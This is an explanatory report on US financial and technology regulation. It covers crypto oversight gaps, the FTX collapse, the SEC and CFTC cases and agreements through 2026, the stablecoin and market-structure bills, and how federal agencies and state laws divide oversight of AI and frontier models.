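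The size of the gap was disputed because it depended on how many tokens were securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *5 Takeaways From the FSOC Report on Crypto-Assets* (2022) notes that the council never defined which tokens were not securities. Davis Polk's *FSOC Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* criticizes the council for not addressing the SEC's claim of jurisdiction over nearly every token except bitcoin. In the industry's view, the gap covered most of the market. The SEC's view implied that it covered little more than bitcoin and that most exchanges were breaking the law by not registering.

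Exchanges also argued that registration was impractical. The rules for stock exchanges are designed for customers who trade through brokers, while token exchanges deal with customers directly and hold their assets. But the SEC could have written different rules for token exchanges, and an exchange could have stopped listing tokens whose legal status was doubtful. Some exchanges benefited from the legal uncertainty as long as the SEC did not sue.

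FSOC also pointed out that a crypto group could put each business under a different regulator, or under none, so that no regulator saw the whole group. FTX was organized this way, and it collapsed less than six weeks after the report came out.

### One thousand dollars at three FTX companies

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the FTX exchange in 2019. By January 2022 investors valued the exchange at $32 billion. Suppose a customer deposited $1,000 at each of three FTX companies that year.

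FTX bought LedgerX, an American venue for crypto derivatives, in October 2021. LedgerX had been registered with the CFTC since 2017 and ran its own clearing house. CFTC rules required it to keep customers' money separate from its own and barred it from using that money for its own business. Its contracts were fully collateralized, meaning that customers put up in advance the most they could lose.

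FTX US ran a spot exchange for Americans. It was registered with the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau and licensed as a money transmitter in some states, though it did not operate in New York. No federal agency examined how it held customers' tokens. In August 2022 the FDIC told FTX US to stop suggesting that customers had deposit insurance.

FTX.com was the main exchange. An Antiguan company owned it, its managers worked in the Bahamas, and a Bahamian subsidiary had registered with that country's securities commission in 2021. The exchange officially barred Americans. In its terms of service, FTX promised that customers kept ownership of their tokens and that it would not lend them.

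### How customers' money reached Alameda

For much of its early history, FTX.com had no bank account for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to accounts controlled by Alameda. One belonged to North Dimension, a shell company whose name did not reveal the connection. When a customer wired $1,000, FTX.com credited the customer with $1,000 in its own database, but Alameda had the cash and could spend it. By 2022 Alameda owed FTX.com about $8 billion for these deposits.

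Alameda could also take assets directly from the exchange. An ordinary customer who borrowed to trade had to post collateral, and FTX's software automatically sold the customer's position if its value fell too far. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder who wrote much of its code, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that the software exempted Alameda from these sales and let its balance fall below zero. Alameda had a credit limit of $65 billion, far more than FTX.com held.

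If, for example, ten customers deposit $1,000 each and Alameda withdraws $8,000, the database still shows ten balances of $1,000, but only $2,000 is left. The first two customers to withdraw get their full $1,000 each, and the other eight get nothing. FTX.com had become as prone to a run as an uninsured bank, although its customers believed it was only storing their assets.

Alameda used the money for trading, investments in start-ups, property in the Bahamas and political donations. In mid-2022, after a fall in crypto prices, its lenders asked for their loans back, and it repaid them largely with FTX customers' money. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she drew up seven versions of its balance sheet so that Bankman-Fried could choose one to show a lender. The version they sent hid the debt to FTX.

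On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. The value of FTT depended on confidence in FTX, so it would be lowest when FTX needed money. On 6 November the head of Binance, a larger exchange, said Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX.com stopped paying them on 8 November. On 11 November FTX.com, FTX US, Alameda and more than 100 related companies filed for bankruptcy.

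The companies' new managers, usually called the debtors, reported in April 2023 that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements. In June they reported that about $8.7 billion of FTX.com customers' assets had been misappropriated. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Wang, Ellison and another executive had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Robert Cleary, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2024 that the group had earlier paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers.

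### What happened to the three deposits

| | LedgerX | FTX US | FTX.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | CFTC | State licensing departments | Securities Commission of The Bahamas |
| In the bankruptcy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assets behind the $1,000 in November 2022 | $1,000 | About $650, on the debtors' figures | Most were missing |
| When the customer could withdraw | At any time | From February 2025 | From February 2025 |
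| Payment on a small claim | $1,000 | About $1,190 | About $1,190 |

LedgerX kept operating, and the estate sold it in 2023 for about $50 million. At FTX US, the debtors found $191 million in assets and $28 million owed by customers, against $335 million owed to customers. This leaves a gap of $116 million, before counting debts between FTX companies. Bankman-Fried insisted that FTX US was solvent and that the debtors had left out money in its bank accounts. Thieves took about $90 million in tokens from FTX US around the time of the bankruptcy, so not all the losses can be blamed on how FTX ran it.

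The payments of $1,190 were based on claims that the court valued at the low prices of November 2022. A customer who held $1,000 of bitcoin then, at about $16,900 a coin, owned roughly 0.059 bitcoin, which was worth about $5,600 by the time of the first payments in February 2025. The estate could pay so much partly because crypto prices had recovered and partly because some of the group's investments had done well. For example, the group had paid $500 million for a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which the estate sold for about $1.3 billion. Customers who got their money back did so more because of these gains than because of any rule that protected them.

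### Whether a federal spot regulator would have prevented the loss

Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate Agriculture Committee in December 2022 that LedgerX's customers were safe because of his agency's rules, and asked for similar authority over spot markets. His argument has some merit. The same owner controlled all three companies, and customers' money stayed intact at the one where a federal regulator required segregation. Japan provides further evidence. Its law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate and mostly offline, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw from February 2023, two years before FTX's other customers were paid.

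But most of the loss was outside any American spot regulator's normal reach. FTX US owed its customers $335 million, less than 4 percent of the amount missing at FTX.com, whose customers were mostly foreign. If the CFTC had required American spot exchanges to register in 2021, FTX US would have come under its rules, but FTX.com could have continued unchanged. The CFTC has pursued foreign exchanges that served Americans without permission, and in 2021 the derivatives exchange BitMEX agreed to pay $100 million to settle such a case. FTX.com avoided much of the risk of a similar case by officially turning Americans away.

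Segregation rules also protect customers only if they are enforced. The futures broker MF Global was registered with the CFTC and required to keep customers' money separate, yet about $1.6 billion was missing when it failed in 2011. A year later the head of another broker, Peregrine Financial, confessed that he had stolen customers' money for nearly twenty years and hidden the theft with forged bank statements. More than $200 million was missing. The Bahamas had a regulator and a special law for crypto exchanges, but neither prevented the collapse of FTX. LedgerX was also small and had belonged to the FTX group for only a year, so its survival is weaker evidence than it first appears.

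A power to examine the whole group would have been more useful. FSOC had also asked Congress to let regulators see and supervise all the affiliates of a crypto company. An examiner with that power could have asked why customers of FTX.com were wiring money to North Dimension, and why Alameda had a negative balance. Bankman-Fried could still have lied or kept records abroad, but he would have had to deceive examiners as well as lenders and auditors.

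American bank supervisors already had a way to see part of the problem through Silvergate, the California bank where North Dimension kept its account. The state and the Federal Reserve supervised Silvergate, and in 2024 its owner agreed to pay them $63 million over failures to monitor customers' transactions. The supervisors could not have regulated FTX through its bank, but Silvergate might have exposed the arrangement by asking why a supposed electronics seller was receiving billions of dollars.

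FSOC distinguished regulatory arbitrage from breaking the law, and FTX did both. Its choice of countries and companies kept most of its business away from strict supervisors, but taking customers' money was fraud whichever agency was in charge. The CFTC used its existing power to sue FTX over that fraud in December 2022, and in 2024 it won an order for $8.7 billion in restitution and another $4 billion in forfeited gains. But it had lacked the authority to inspect FTX's spot business before the money was gone.

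### FTX's lobbying for the 2022 bill

Bankman-Fried had been campaigning for a law that would fill part of the gap. In August 2022 Debbie Stabenow, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, and John Boozman, its senior Republican, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have required spot exchanges for "digital commodities", including bitcoin and ether, to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets separate and manage conflicts of interest. Fees from the industry would have paid for the supervision. The bill excluded securities but did not define how to tell them from digital commodities, so exchanges and the SEC could have kept disputing the status of most other tokens.

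Bankman-Fried testified before congressional committees, publicly supported the bill and employed a former CFTC commissioner as head of policy. He and his colleagues were among that year's largest political donors. Prosecutors later said more than $100 million of customers' money went to campaign contributions, some made in other people's names. FTX was also asking the CFTC to let LedgerX offer leveraged trading directly to the public, with software that would sell losing positions at any hour. FSOC listed this kind of business as one of the three gaps it identified, because ordinary investors could lose their positions without a broker in between. FTX withdrew the request on the day it filed for bankruptcy.

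FTX had commercial reasons to prefer the CFTC. The agency had a budget of about $320 million in 2022, against roughly $2 billion for the SEC, and it already knew the company through LedgerX. Registration might also have burdened smaller competitors more than FTX. Developers of decentralized exchanges, which run on software without a central operator, feared they could not comply at all. Many attacked Bankman-Fried in October when he published his own proposals for the industry.

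The bill's rules on segregating customer assets and on conflicts of interest would have banned, for American customers, much of what FTX was doing abroad, so its supporters in Congress could reasonably say the collapse proved the need for it. But Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter a few days after the bankruptcy that his public support for regulation had been "just PR", and after that few politicians wanted to pass a law he had helped promote. The committee never voted on the bill, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

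## Court rulings, reversals and a failed statute, 2023 to 2026

After the 2022 bill expired, token exchanges still had no federal rules written for them, and the SEC kept setting policy mainly through lawsuits. It brought 125 crypto cases between April 2021 and December 2024 (Riely, Boyle and colleagues, 2026, *SEC and CFTC Enter Historic Memorandum of Understanding, Launch Joint Harmonization Initiative*). Crypto cases made up nearly half of the CFTC's enforcement docket in fiscal 2023. Coinbase had petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules instead. The SEC refused in December 2023, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained why.

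### The suits against Binance and Coinbase

The SEC sued Binance on 5 June 2023 and Coinbase the next day. It accused Coinbase of running an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering any of them. That claim required at least one token on Coinbase to be a security, so the complaint named 13, including Solana and Cardano. The Binance complaint also alleged that the company's founder, Changpeng Zhao, could divert customers' assets to a trading firm he owned, much as FTX had done.

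The CFTC had already sued Binance in March over unregistered derivatives trading. It classified the Binance-branded stablecoin, BUSD, as a commodity, while the SEC called it a security. Both agencies could have been right, since the two definitions overlap, but a company handling BUSD could not tell which rules it had to follow.

### Two judges and the buyers on exchanges

Two judges of the federal court in Manhattan disagreed about how securities law treats people who buy tokens on exchanges. On 13 July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled in the SEC's 2020 case against Ripple. She held that Ripple's direct sales of about $729 million of its token XRP to institutions were investment contracts, and therefore securities, but that its anonymous sales of roughly $757 million of XRP on exchanges were not. Buyers on an exchange could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to a stranger, so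 she saw no reason for them to expect Ripple to use it to raise the token's value. She did not rule on resales by other owners.

On 31 July Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin and its sister token had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. He wrote that the Howey test does not depend on how a buyer acquired the asset. Terraform had publicly promised that its work would make all holders' tokens more valuable, and that promise also reached people who bought on exchanges.

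Suppose a hedge fund buys $1,000 of a token from the company that created it, and a teacher buys $1,000 of it on an exchange after reading the same website. Under Torres's approach, securities law may protect the fund but not the teacher, who probably needs the protection more. But her ruling fits better than Rakoff's with the idea that an investment contract requires some connection between the promoter and the buyer. Torres also ruled at a later stage, after both sides had presented evidence, while Rakoff had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true.

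Neither ruling bound other judges. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the same court, let most of the Coinbase case proceed and agreed with Rakoff that buying on an exchange does not rule out an investment contract. In June a judge in Washington let most of the Binance case proceed but dismissed the claim about other people's resales of Binance's own token. In January 2025 Failla allowed Coinbase to seek an early appeal, which could have settled the question, but the SEC dropped the case before the appeals court heard it. Ripple and the SEC abandoned their own appeals that August, leaving in place both Torres's ruling and a $125 million penalty.

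### The SEC changes course

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office again, the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force on crypto. Two days later the SEC withdrew accounting guidance from 2022 that had discouraged banks from storing tokens. The guidance required a bank that held $1 billion of bitcoin for customers to record a $1 billion liability on its own balance sheet. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February and the Binance case in May. The CFTC reorganized its enforcement division in February to concentrate on fraud.

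SEC staff also published statements between February and August 2025 saying that securities law did not cover most meme coins (tokens based on jokes or trends), some stablecoins and the usual ways of running a blockchain. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that these statements had "no legal force or effect". The companies that had escaped the lawsuits therefore still had no binding answer on whether their tokens were securities.

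### The GENIUS Act

Congress has settled how to classify one kind of token, the payment stablecoin, which its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Once the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, takes effect, a payment stablecoin from a permitted issuer will be neither a security nor a commodity, and its supervisor will depend on the issuer. The act requires issuers to hold at least $1 in cash, short-term Treasury securities or similar safe assets for every $1 of stablecoins.

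| Issuer | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union | The parent's federal regulator: the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC or NCUA |
| Nonbank company or uninsured national bank with federal approval | OCC |
| Company with state approval and no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding | The state's regulator |

A state can supervise stablecoin issuers only if a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC finds its rules "substantially similar" to the federal ones. An issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to come under federal supervision alongside its state regulator. If it doesn't, and has no waiver, it must stop issuing new stablecoins until it shrinks below the limit. The limit makes it harder for a state to use lenient supervision to attract a very large issuer. Circle's USDC, with more than $60 billion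 outstanding in mid-2025, was already far above the limit.

Congress gave the regulators until July 2026 to write the detailed rules. The FDIC proposed application procedures in December 2025, and the OCC proposed a fuller set of rules in February 2026. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the federal regulators issue final rules if that is earlier. Final rules issued after 20 September 2026 would not bring the date forward.

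The act also bans issuers from paying people interest for holding a stablecoin. But an exchange that does not issue the stablecoin can pay its customers "rewards". Suppose the reserves behind $1,000 of stablecoins earn $40 a year. The issuer could keep $15 and pay $25 to the exchange, which could pass $20 on to the customer. For the customer, this is much like earning 2 percent interest. Money market funds once got around the caps on bank interest in a similar way.

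### The memorandum of 11 March 2026

For other tokens, the SEC and the CFTC tried to settle their boundary themselves. In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), they reject a "turf war" mentality and promise to clarify product definitions together. They will try to warn each other of proposals to list new crypto products or derivatives, and to identify overlapping investigations at the start.

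They also agreed to arrange direct access to each other's swap data, almost sixteen years after Congress divided oversight of swaps between them. Each agency can still decide what to share. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and changes neither agency's jurisdiction, so its effect will depend on later rules and guidance, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) points out.

One of its aims is to let "super-apps" offer several kinds of financial products on one platform. Riely and colleagues explain that existing rules generally prevent an exchange from offering securities and other assets on the same platform. An exchange that registered with the SEC before 2025 might have had to give up bitcoin and ether, which made up most of its trading. This supports the exchanges' complaint that registration was impractical.

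### Five categories of token

The SEC and CFTC's joint interpretation, dated 17 March 2026, replaced the SEC staff's 2019 framework. In it, the SEC divides tokens into five categories, and the CFTC commits to applying its own law consistently with them.

| Category | What it is | Examples | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token that gets its value from a working blockchain system and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
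| Digital collectible | A token people collect or use, such as art or a meme coin | CryptoPunks | No, though a share of one may be |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership or credential | Ethereum domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | A token designed to keep a stable value | Payment stablecoins | Depends on its features and issuer |
| Digital security | A share, bond or other security in token form | Tokenised shares | Yes |

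Reports differ on how many digital commodities the SEC named. FinTech Weekly's *SEC Names Bitcoin, Ether, Solana and 13 More Crypto Assets Digital Commodities* counts 16, and the law firm Jenner & Block counts 18. The SEC's main text lists 16, and a footnote adds Algorand and LBRY Credits. The SEC chose the 16 because each already had futures contracts trading on a CFTC-regulated exchange, but a token can qualify as a digital commodity without them.

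Jenner & Block says the list directly contradicts earlier enforcement actions. The list includes Solana and Cardano, which the SEC called securities when it sued Coinbase. In 2022 a New Hampshire court found that LBRY had sold LBRY Credits in violation of securities law, but that ruling conflicts less with the list because the SEC now treats a token separately from the promises made when selling it. A company can therefore break securities law by the way it sells a commodity.

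### When a token separates from its seller's promises

Under the interpretation, the sale of a digital commodity, collectible or tool involves an investment contract if the issuer attracts buyers with promises of important work that should earn them a profit. Promises count only if the issuer made or authorized them and they reached the buyer no later than the sale. A specific plan with a budget, staff and deadlines is more likely to count than a vague one.

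If a company sells tokens to build a storage network, someone who resells a token while the company is still building may be selling a security, provided the new buyer can reasonably expect the company to keep its promises. This no longer applies once the company announces that it has finished the work or clearly announces that it has abandoned the network. If it abandons the network, the original investors can still sue over fraud or an unregistered sale.

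This position falls between those of the two Manhattan judges. As Rakoff held, an issuer's promise can extend to someone who buys on an exchange. But as in Torres's ruling, the result depends on what that buyer could reasonably expect from the issuer.

Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) warns that the rule creates a perverse incentive for issuers to disclose less before a sale. The rule's text supports this concern, because the SEC urges issuers to describe their plans in detail, yet those details make securities law more likely to apply. An issuer that offers only vague enthusiasm may avoid registration, and its buyers would know less about their purchase.

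Davis Polk objects that it is still unclear how long a token stays subject to an investment contract. An exchange that lists 200 tokens would have to track the promises of 200 issuers and judge when each issuer had kept or abandoned them. The SEC has given exchanges firmer answers for the tokens it named than for new ones, which are likely to cause most of the disputes.

The interpretation also widened the gap in spot markets that FSOC had described in 2022, or at least made it more certain. Now that the agencies agree that XRP, Solana and other tokens are not securities, neither can require an exchange to register merely for selling these tokens to customers who pay in full.

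### Perpetual futures and tokenised shares

The CFTC had clearer legal authority over derivatives. On 29 May 2026 it approved a perpetual bitcoin contract from Kalshi, the exchange involved in the dispute over sports contracts, as Markets Media's *CFTC Approves Perpetual Contracts* (2026) reported. The contract has no expiry date to bring its price into line with bitcoin's, so regular payments between traders are used to keep the two prices close. If bitcoin costs $100,000 and the contract trades at $101,000, those who have bought the contract pay those who have sold it, which discourages buying and encourages selling until the gap closes.

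According to Lowenstein Sandler, the CFTC relied on bitcoin's large and active spot market, which makes this mechanism harder to manipulate. It treated the contract as a future, not a swap. On the same day, its staff let Coinbase offer customers similar contracts from Deribit, an affiliated foreign exchange, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps* (2026). Willkie (2026) notes that the approval covers only bitcoin and similar digital commodities, and that an accompanying policy statement is not binding.

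Tokenised shares are securities whatever technology records them, so they raise a different problem. In September 2026 the SEC granted a temporary exemption for them. Since 1996, Congress has allowed the SEC to waive parts of securities law when this serves the public interest and protects investors. The SEC had warned in March that a token holder may not have the same rights as a shareholder. For example, if an unrelated firm issues a token that tracks a company's share price, the buyer may have no vote in the company and may lose money if the issuer fails.

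### How the CLARITY Act would have divided authority

Only Congress could give the CFTC general authority over spot exchanges. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would have left the SEC in charge of sales that raise money for a project and given the CFTC authority over most later trading, according to Mondaq's *Clarity Delayed* (2026).

| Activity | Law in 2026 | Under the CLARITY Act |
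|---|---|---|
| A company sells tokens to pay for a project | SEC, if the sale involves an investment contract | SEC |
| An exchange trades digital commodities for customers who pay in full | State licences; the CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation | Registration with the CFTC |
| Software runs a market with no central operator | Disputed | Mainly the CFTC, with exemptions from some anti-money-laundering rules |

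Under the bill, the SEC would have regulated the storage company's sale of its tokens, and the CFTC would normally have regulated the exchange where buyers later resold them. The bill also defined decentralization so that a company could not claim the exemptions while secretly keeping control of the software.

Critics said the industry preferred the CFTC because it would face less scrutiny there, but crypto executives denied that they were looking for a lenient regulator. The bill would also have made the much smaller agency responsible for millions of retail customers. More funding could have met part of the objection, but the CFTC also lacked members. When Michael Selig became chairman in December 2025, he was the only member of a five-seat commission. By March 2026, the SEC's three members were all Republicans. CoinGeek's *US crypto sector in mad holiday rush* (2025) reported that the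 open issues in the Senate talks included minority-party seats on the agencies, who would classify tokens, and how far software developers should answer for misuse.

### Why the bill failed

The House passed the crypto bill by 294 to 134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favour. Senators then rewrote it, and on 15 September 2026 a motion to take it up failed by 49 to 50, with 60 votes needed. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats and got none. According to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), four Republicans also voted no. One of them, Thom Tillis, then filed a motion to reconsider the vote. Senate rules do not allow members who voted on the losing side to file such a motion, so his no vote alone does not show that he opposed the bill.

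The dispute over officials' holdings seems to have hurt the bill most. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto in 2025. Days before the vote, Republicans added a ban on federally elected officials and their spouses issuing their own tokens, and a requirement to sell "significant" stakes in the industry. Democrats objected that the Justice Department, led by Trump's former lawyer, would enforce the ethics rules, and critics thought the wording would let the president keep some of his holdings.

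The second dispute was over stablecoin rewards. The bill would have allowed rewards for activities such as making payments but not for simply holding a stablecoin. Banks considered this a way around the GENIUS Act's ban on interest and feared that customers would move their deposits. Community banks said they would then have less to lend to farmers and small businesses. Crypto companies compared the rewards to cash back on a credit card.

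Neither dispute was about whether the SEC or the CFTC should oversee a token. 21Shares' *What the 2026 US midterms change for digital asset regulation* (2026) attributes the defeat to these two disputes alone. The company sells crypto funds and wanted a law, but the House vote supports its account, since many House Democrats had accepted a similar division of authority between the agencies. Jurisdiction still mattered to some senators, and without the two disputes the bill might still have failed over the CFTC's resources or the treatment of software developers.

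### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with control beginning in January 2027. Crypto campaign groups had spent $170 million, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026), including more than $60 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. TD Cowen, an investment bank, thinks progress on the bill is unlikely for two years.

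Some Democrats are more hopeful. On 1 December Representatives Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer said they saw a way to pass a new version in 2027 with stronger ethics rules and investor protections, MeriTalk (2026) reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is in line to chair the Banking Committee, had said before the election that she would negotiate a bill that "dials back the corruption", according to The Block's *Crypto braces for potential shift in congressional oversight after midterms* (2026). Trump could veto such a bill, and the provisions most likely to win Democratic votes would cost him money.

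### How long the agencies' measures can last

21Shares correctly argues that a change of control in Congress does not by itself undo the SEC's interpretations, but a future SEC or a court could undo them. The March interpretation replaced the 2019 framework without a vote in Congress or prior public comment, and a later commission could replace it the same way if it explained the change. The SEC said it might revise the document after receiving comments.

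Courts do not have to accept the SEC's interpretation either, as Venable points out, and it does not settle how state securities laws apply. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A private investor could still persuade a judge to follow Rakoff and find that a token on the SEC's list had been sold under an investment contract.

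Some of the changes will be harder to reverse. The SEC dismissed the Coinbase and Binance cases permanently, so it cannot bring the same claims again, though it could sue over later conduct. If a new commission punished companies for following the March interpretation, they would have a good argument that they lacked fair notice. The GENIUS Act is more secure than either because only Congress can repeal it, though regulators can still enforce it weakly.

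The agencies are now trying to turn their guidance into formal rules. *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* (Ullman and Wastler, 2026) describes a proposed SEC regulation, open for public comment until 20 October, that would exempt some token sales from registration. The CFTC is preparing rules for "crypto asset markets", where customers could trade with borrowed money. It can do this because the law already treats most such trades like futures. Formal rules take longer to repeal than an interpretation, but they cannot give the CFTC power over trades that customers pay for in full. An exchange that offers only those trades and lists only digital commodities would still depend mainly on state licences, as FTX US did in 2022.

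## How oversight of AI is divided in 2026

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. Agencies oversee its use in their own fields, while other bodies and laws deal with frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time), however they are used. Most federal work on frontier models is voluntary, so developers' binding duties come mainly from the states.

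### Agencies that reach AI through older mandates

| Agency | When it has authority over AI | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A company sells software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | Review most higher-risk products before sale and inspect the manufacturer |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The software is part of a vehicle | Set safety standards, demand crash reports and order recalls, but not approve a car before sale |
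| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A company deceives consumers or treats them unfairly; banks are exempt | Investigate and sue |
| OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC | A bank uses the software | Examine the bank and the services that suppliers perform for it |
| SEC | A broker, fund adviser or listed company uses AI or makes claims about it | Examine registered firms and sue over false statements |

These agencies often don't need a rule specific to AI. Under the ordinary law against misleading clients, two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 in March 2024 for false claims about their use of AI.

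The FDA's authority over a product depends on what its maker intends it for. Software sold to find strokes on brain scans is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually is not, even if a user uploads the same scan.

### The supplier that the credit union regulator cannot examine

Many firms rent an AI model from a supplier instead of building one, and the agency that regulates the firm may have no authority over the supplier. GAO found in its 2025 report on AI in financial services that financial regulators mostly oversee AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. Under a 1962 law, the three bank agencies can also examine technology companies that perform services for banks. GAO noted that the NCUA, the credit union regulator, cannot examine technology companies that serve credit unions.

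If a supplier's lending model wrongly rejects certain applicants at one national bank and 300 credit unions, the OCC can examine the supplier's work for the bank. The NCUA can question each credit union, but it cannot inspect the supplier or order it to correct the model.

Congress temporarily closed this jurisdictional gap once before, when it gave the NCUA power over suppliers to deal with the year 2000 computer problem, but it let that power lapse at the end of 2001. In 2015 and again in 2025, GAO asked Congress to restore it. Credit union trade groups have objected that their members would bear the cost. GAO also told the NCUA to broaden its guidance on managing the risks of models, which the agency could do without a new law.

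### The federal centre and its legal basis

The main federal office for testing frontier models is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order in September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre then became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

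The centre's legal basis is NIST's general AI mandate in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, which provides for voluntary standards, test facilities and cooperative agreements. The mandate does not mention the centre or give NIST power to inspect developers, so the centre tests models by agreement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

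The centre is also short of money and leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November, the US centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and funding.

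The federal government used trade law to block frontier models in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier but had little influence on the decision. A House bill would establish the centre in law and study whether it needs more authority.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives a leading role to another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

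The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Publishing the tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. The federation proposes independent assessors with security clearances, who could check the tests while keeping them secret.

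### What triggers the frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law is SB 315. California and New York use the amount of computation in training as a trigger, which a developer can estimate before it knows what a model can do. For many language models, the approximate number of operations is

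6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values, called parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the two states' threshold of 10²⁶. Training on twice as much text would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross it. California also counts later fine-tuning.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty or request | Enforcer |
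|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; send the state summaries of risk assessments | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
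| California SB 813 | None; taking part is voluntary | Submit a model to an independent verifier | The Government Operations Agency certifies the verifiers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, on a classified test | Give the government early access, voluntarily | None |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Adopt internal controls and audits, voluntarily | None |

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties, all of which involve publishing or reporting information. SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The risk assessments and incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York placed its AI office in the department that also licenses crypto firms.

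A computation threshold exempts small projects, and the revenue test exempts start-ups from the most extensive duties. But a more efficient developer may build an equally dangerous model with less computation. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The NSA's capability test is tied more closely to the danger, but it can work only after someone has tested the model.

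In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 provides for independent organizations to assess models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the first verifiers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reproduces a news report that shows why independence matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated an attack on the software platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one in the attack.

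### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It states a belief that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding foreign-investment agreements, notes that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly on standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the move towards self-regulation largely positive, though with questions unanswered. Companies can agree on standards faster than Congress can legislate, but a signatory would not break the law by ignoring the accord.

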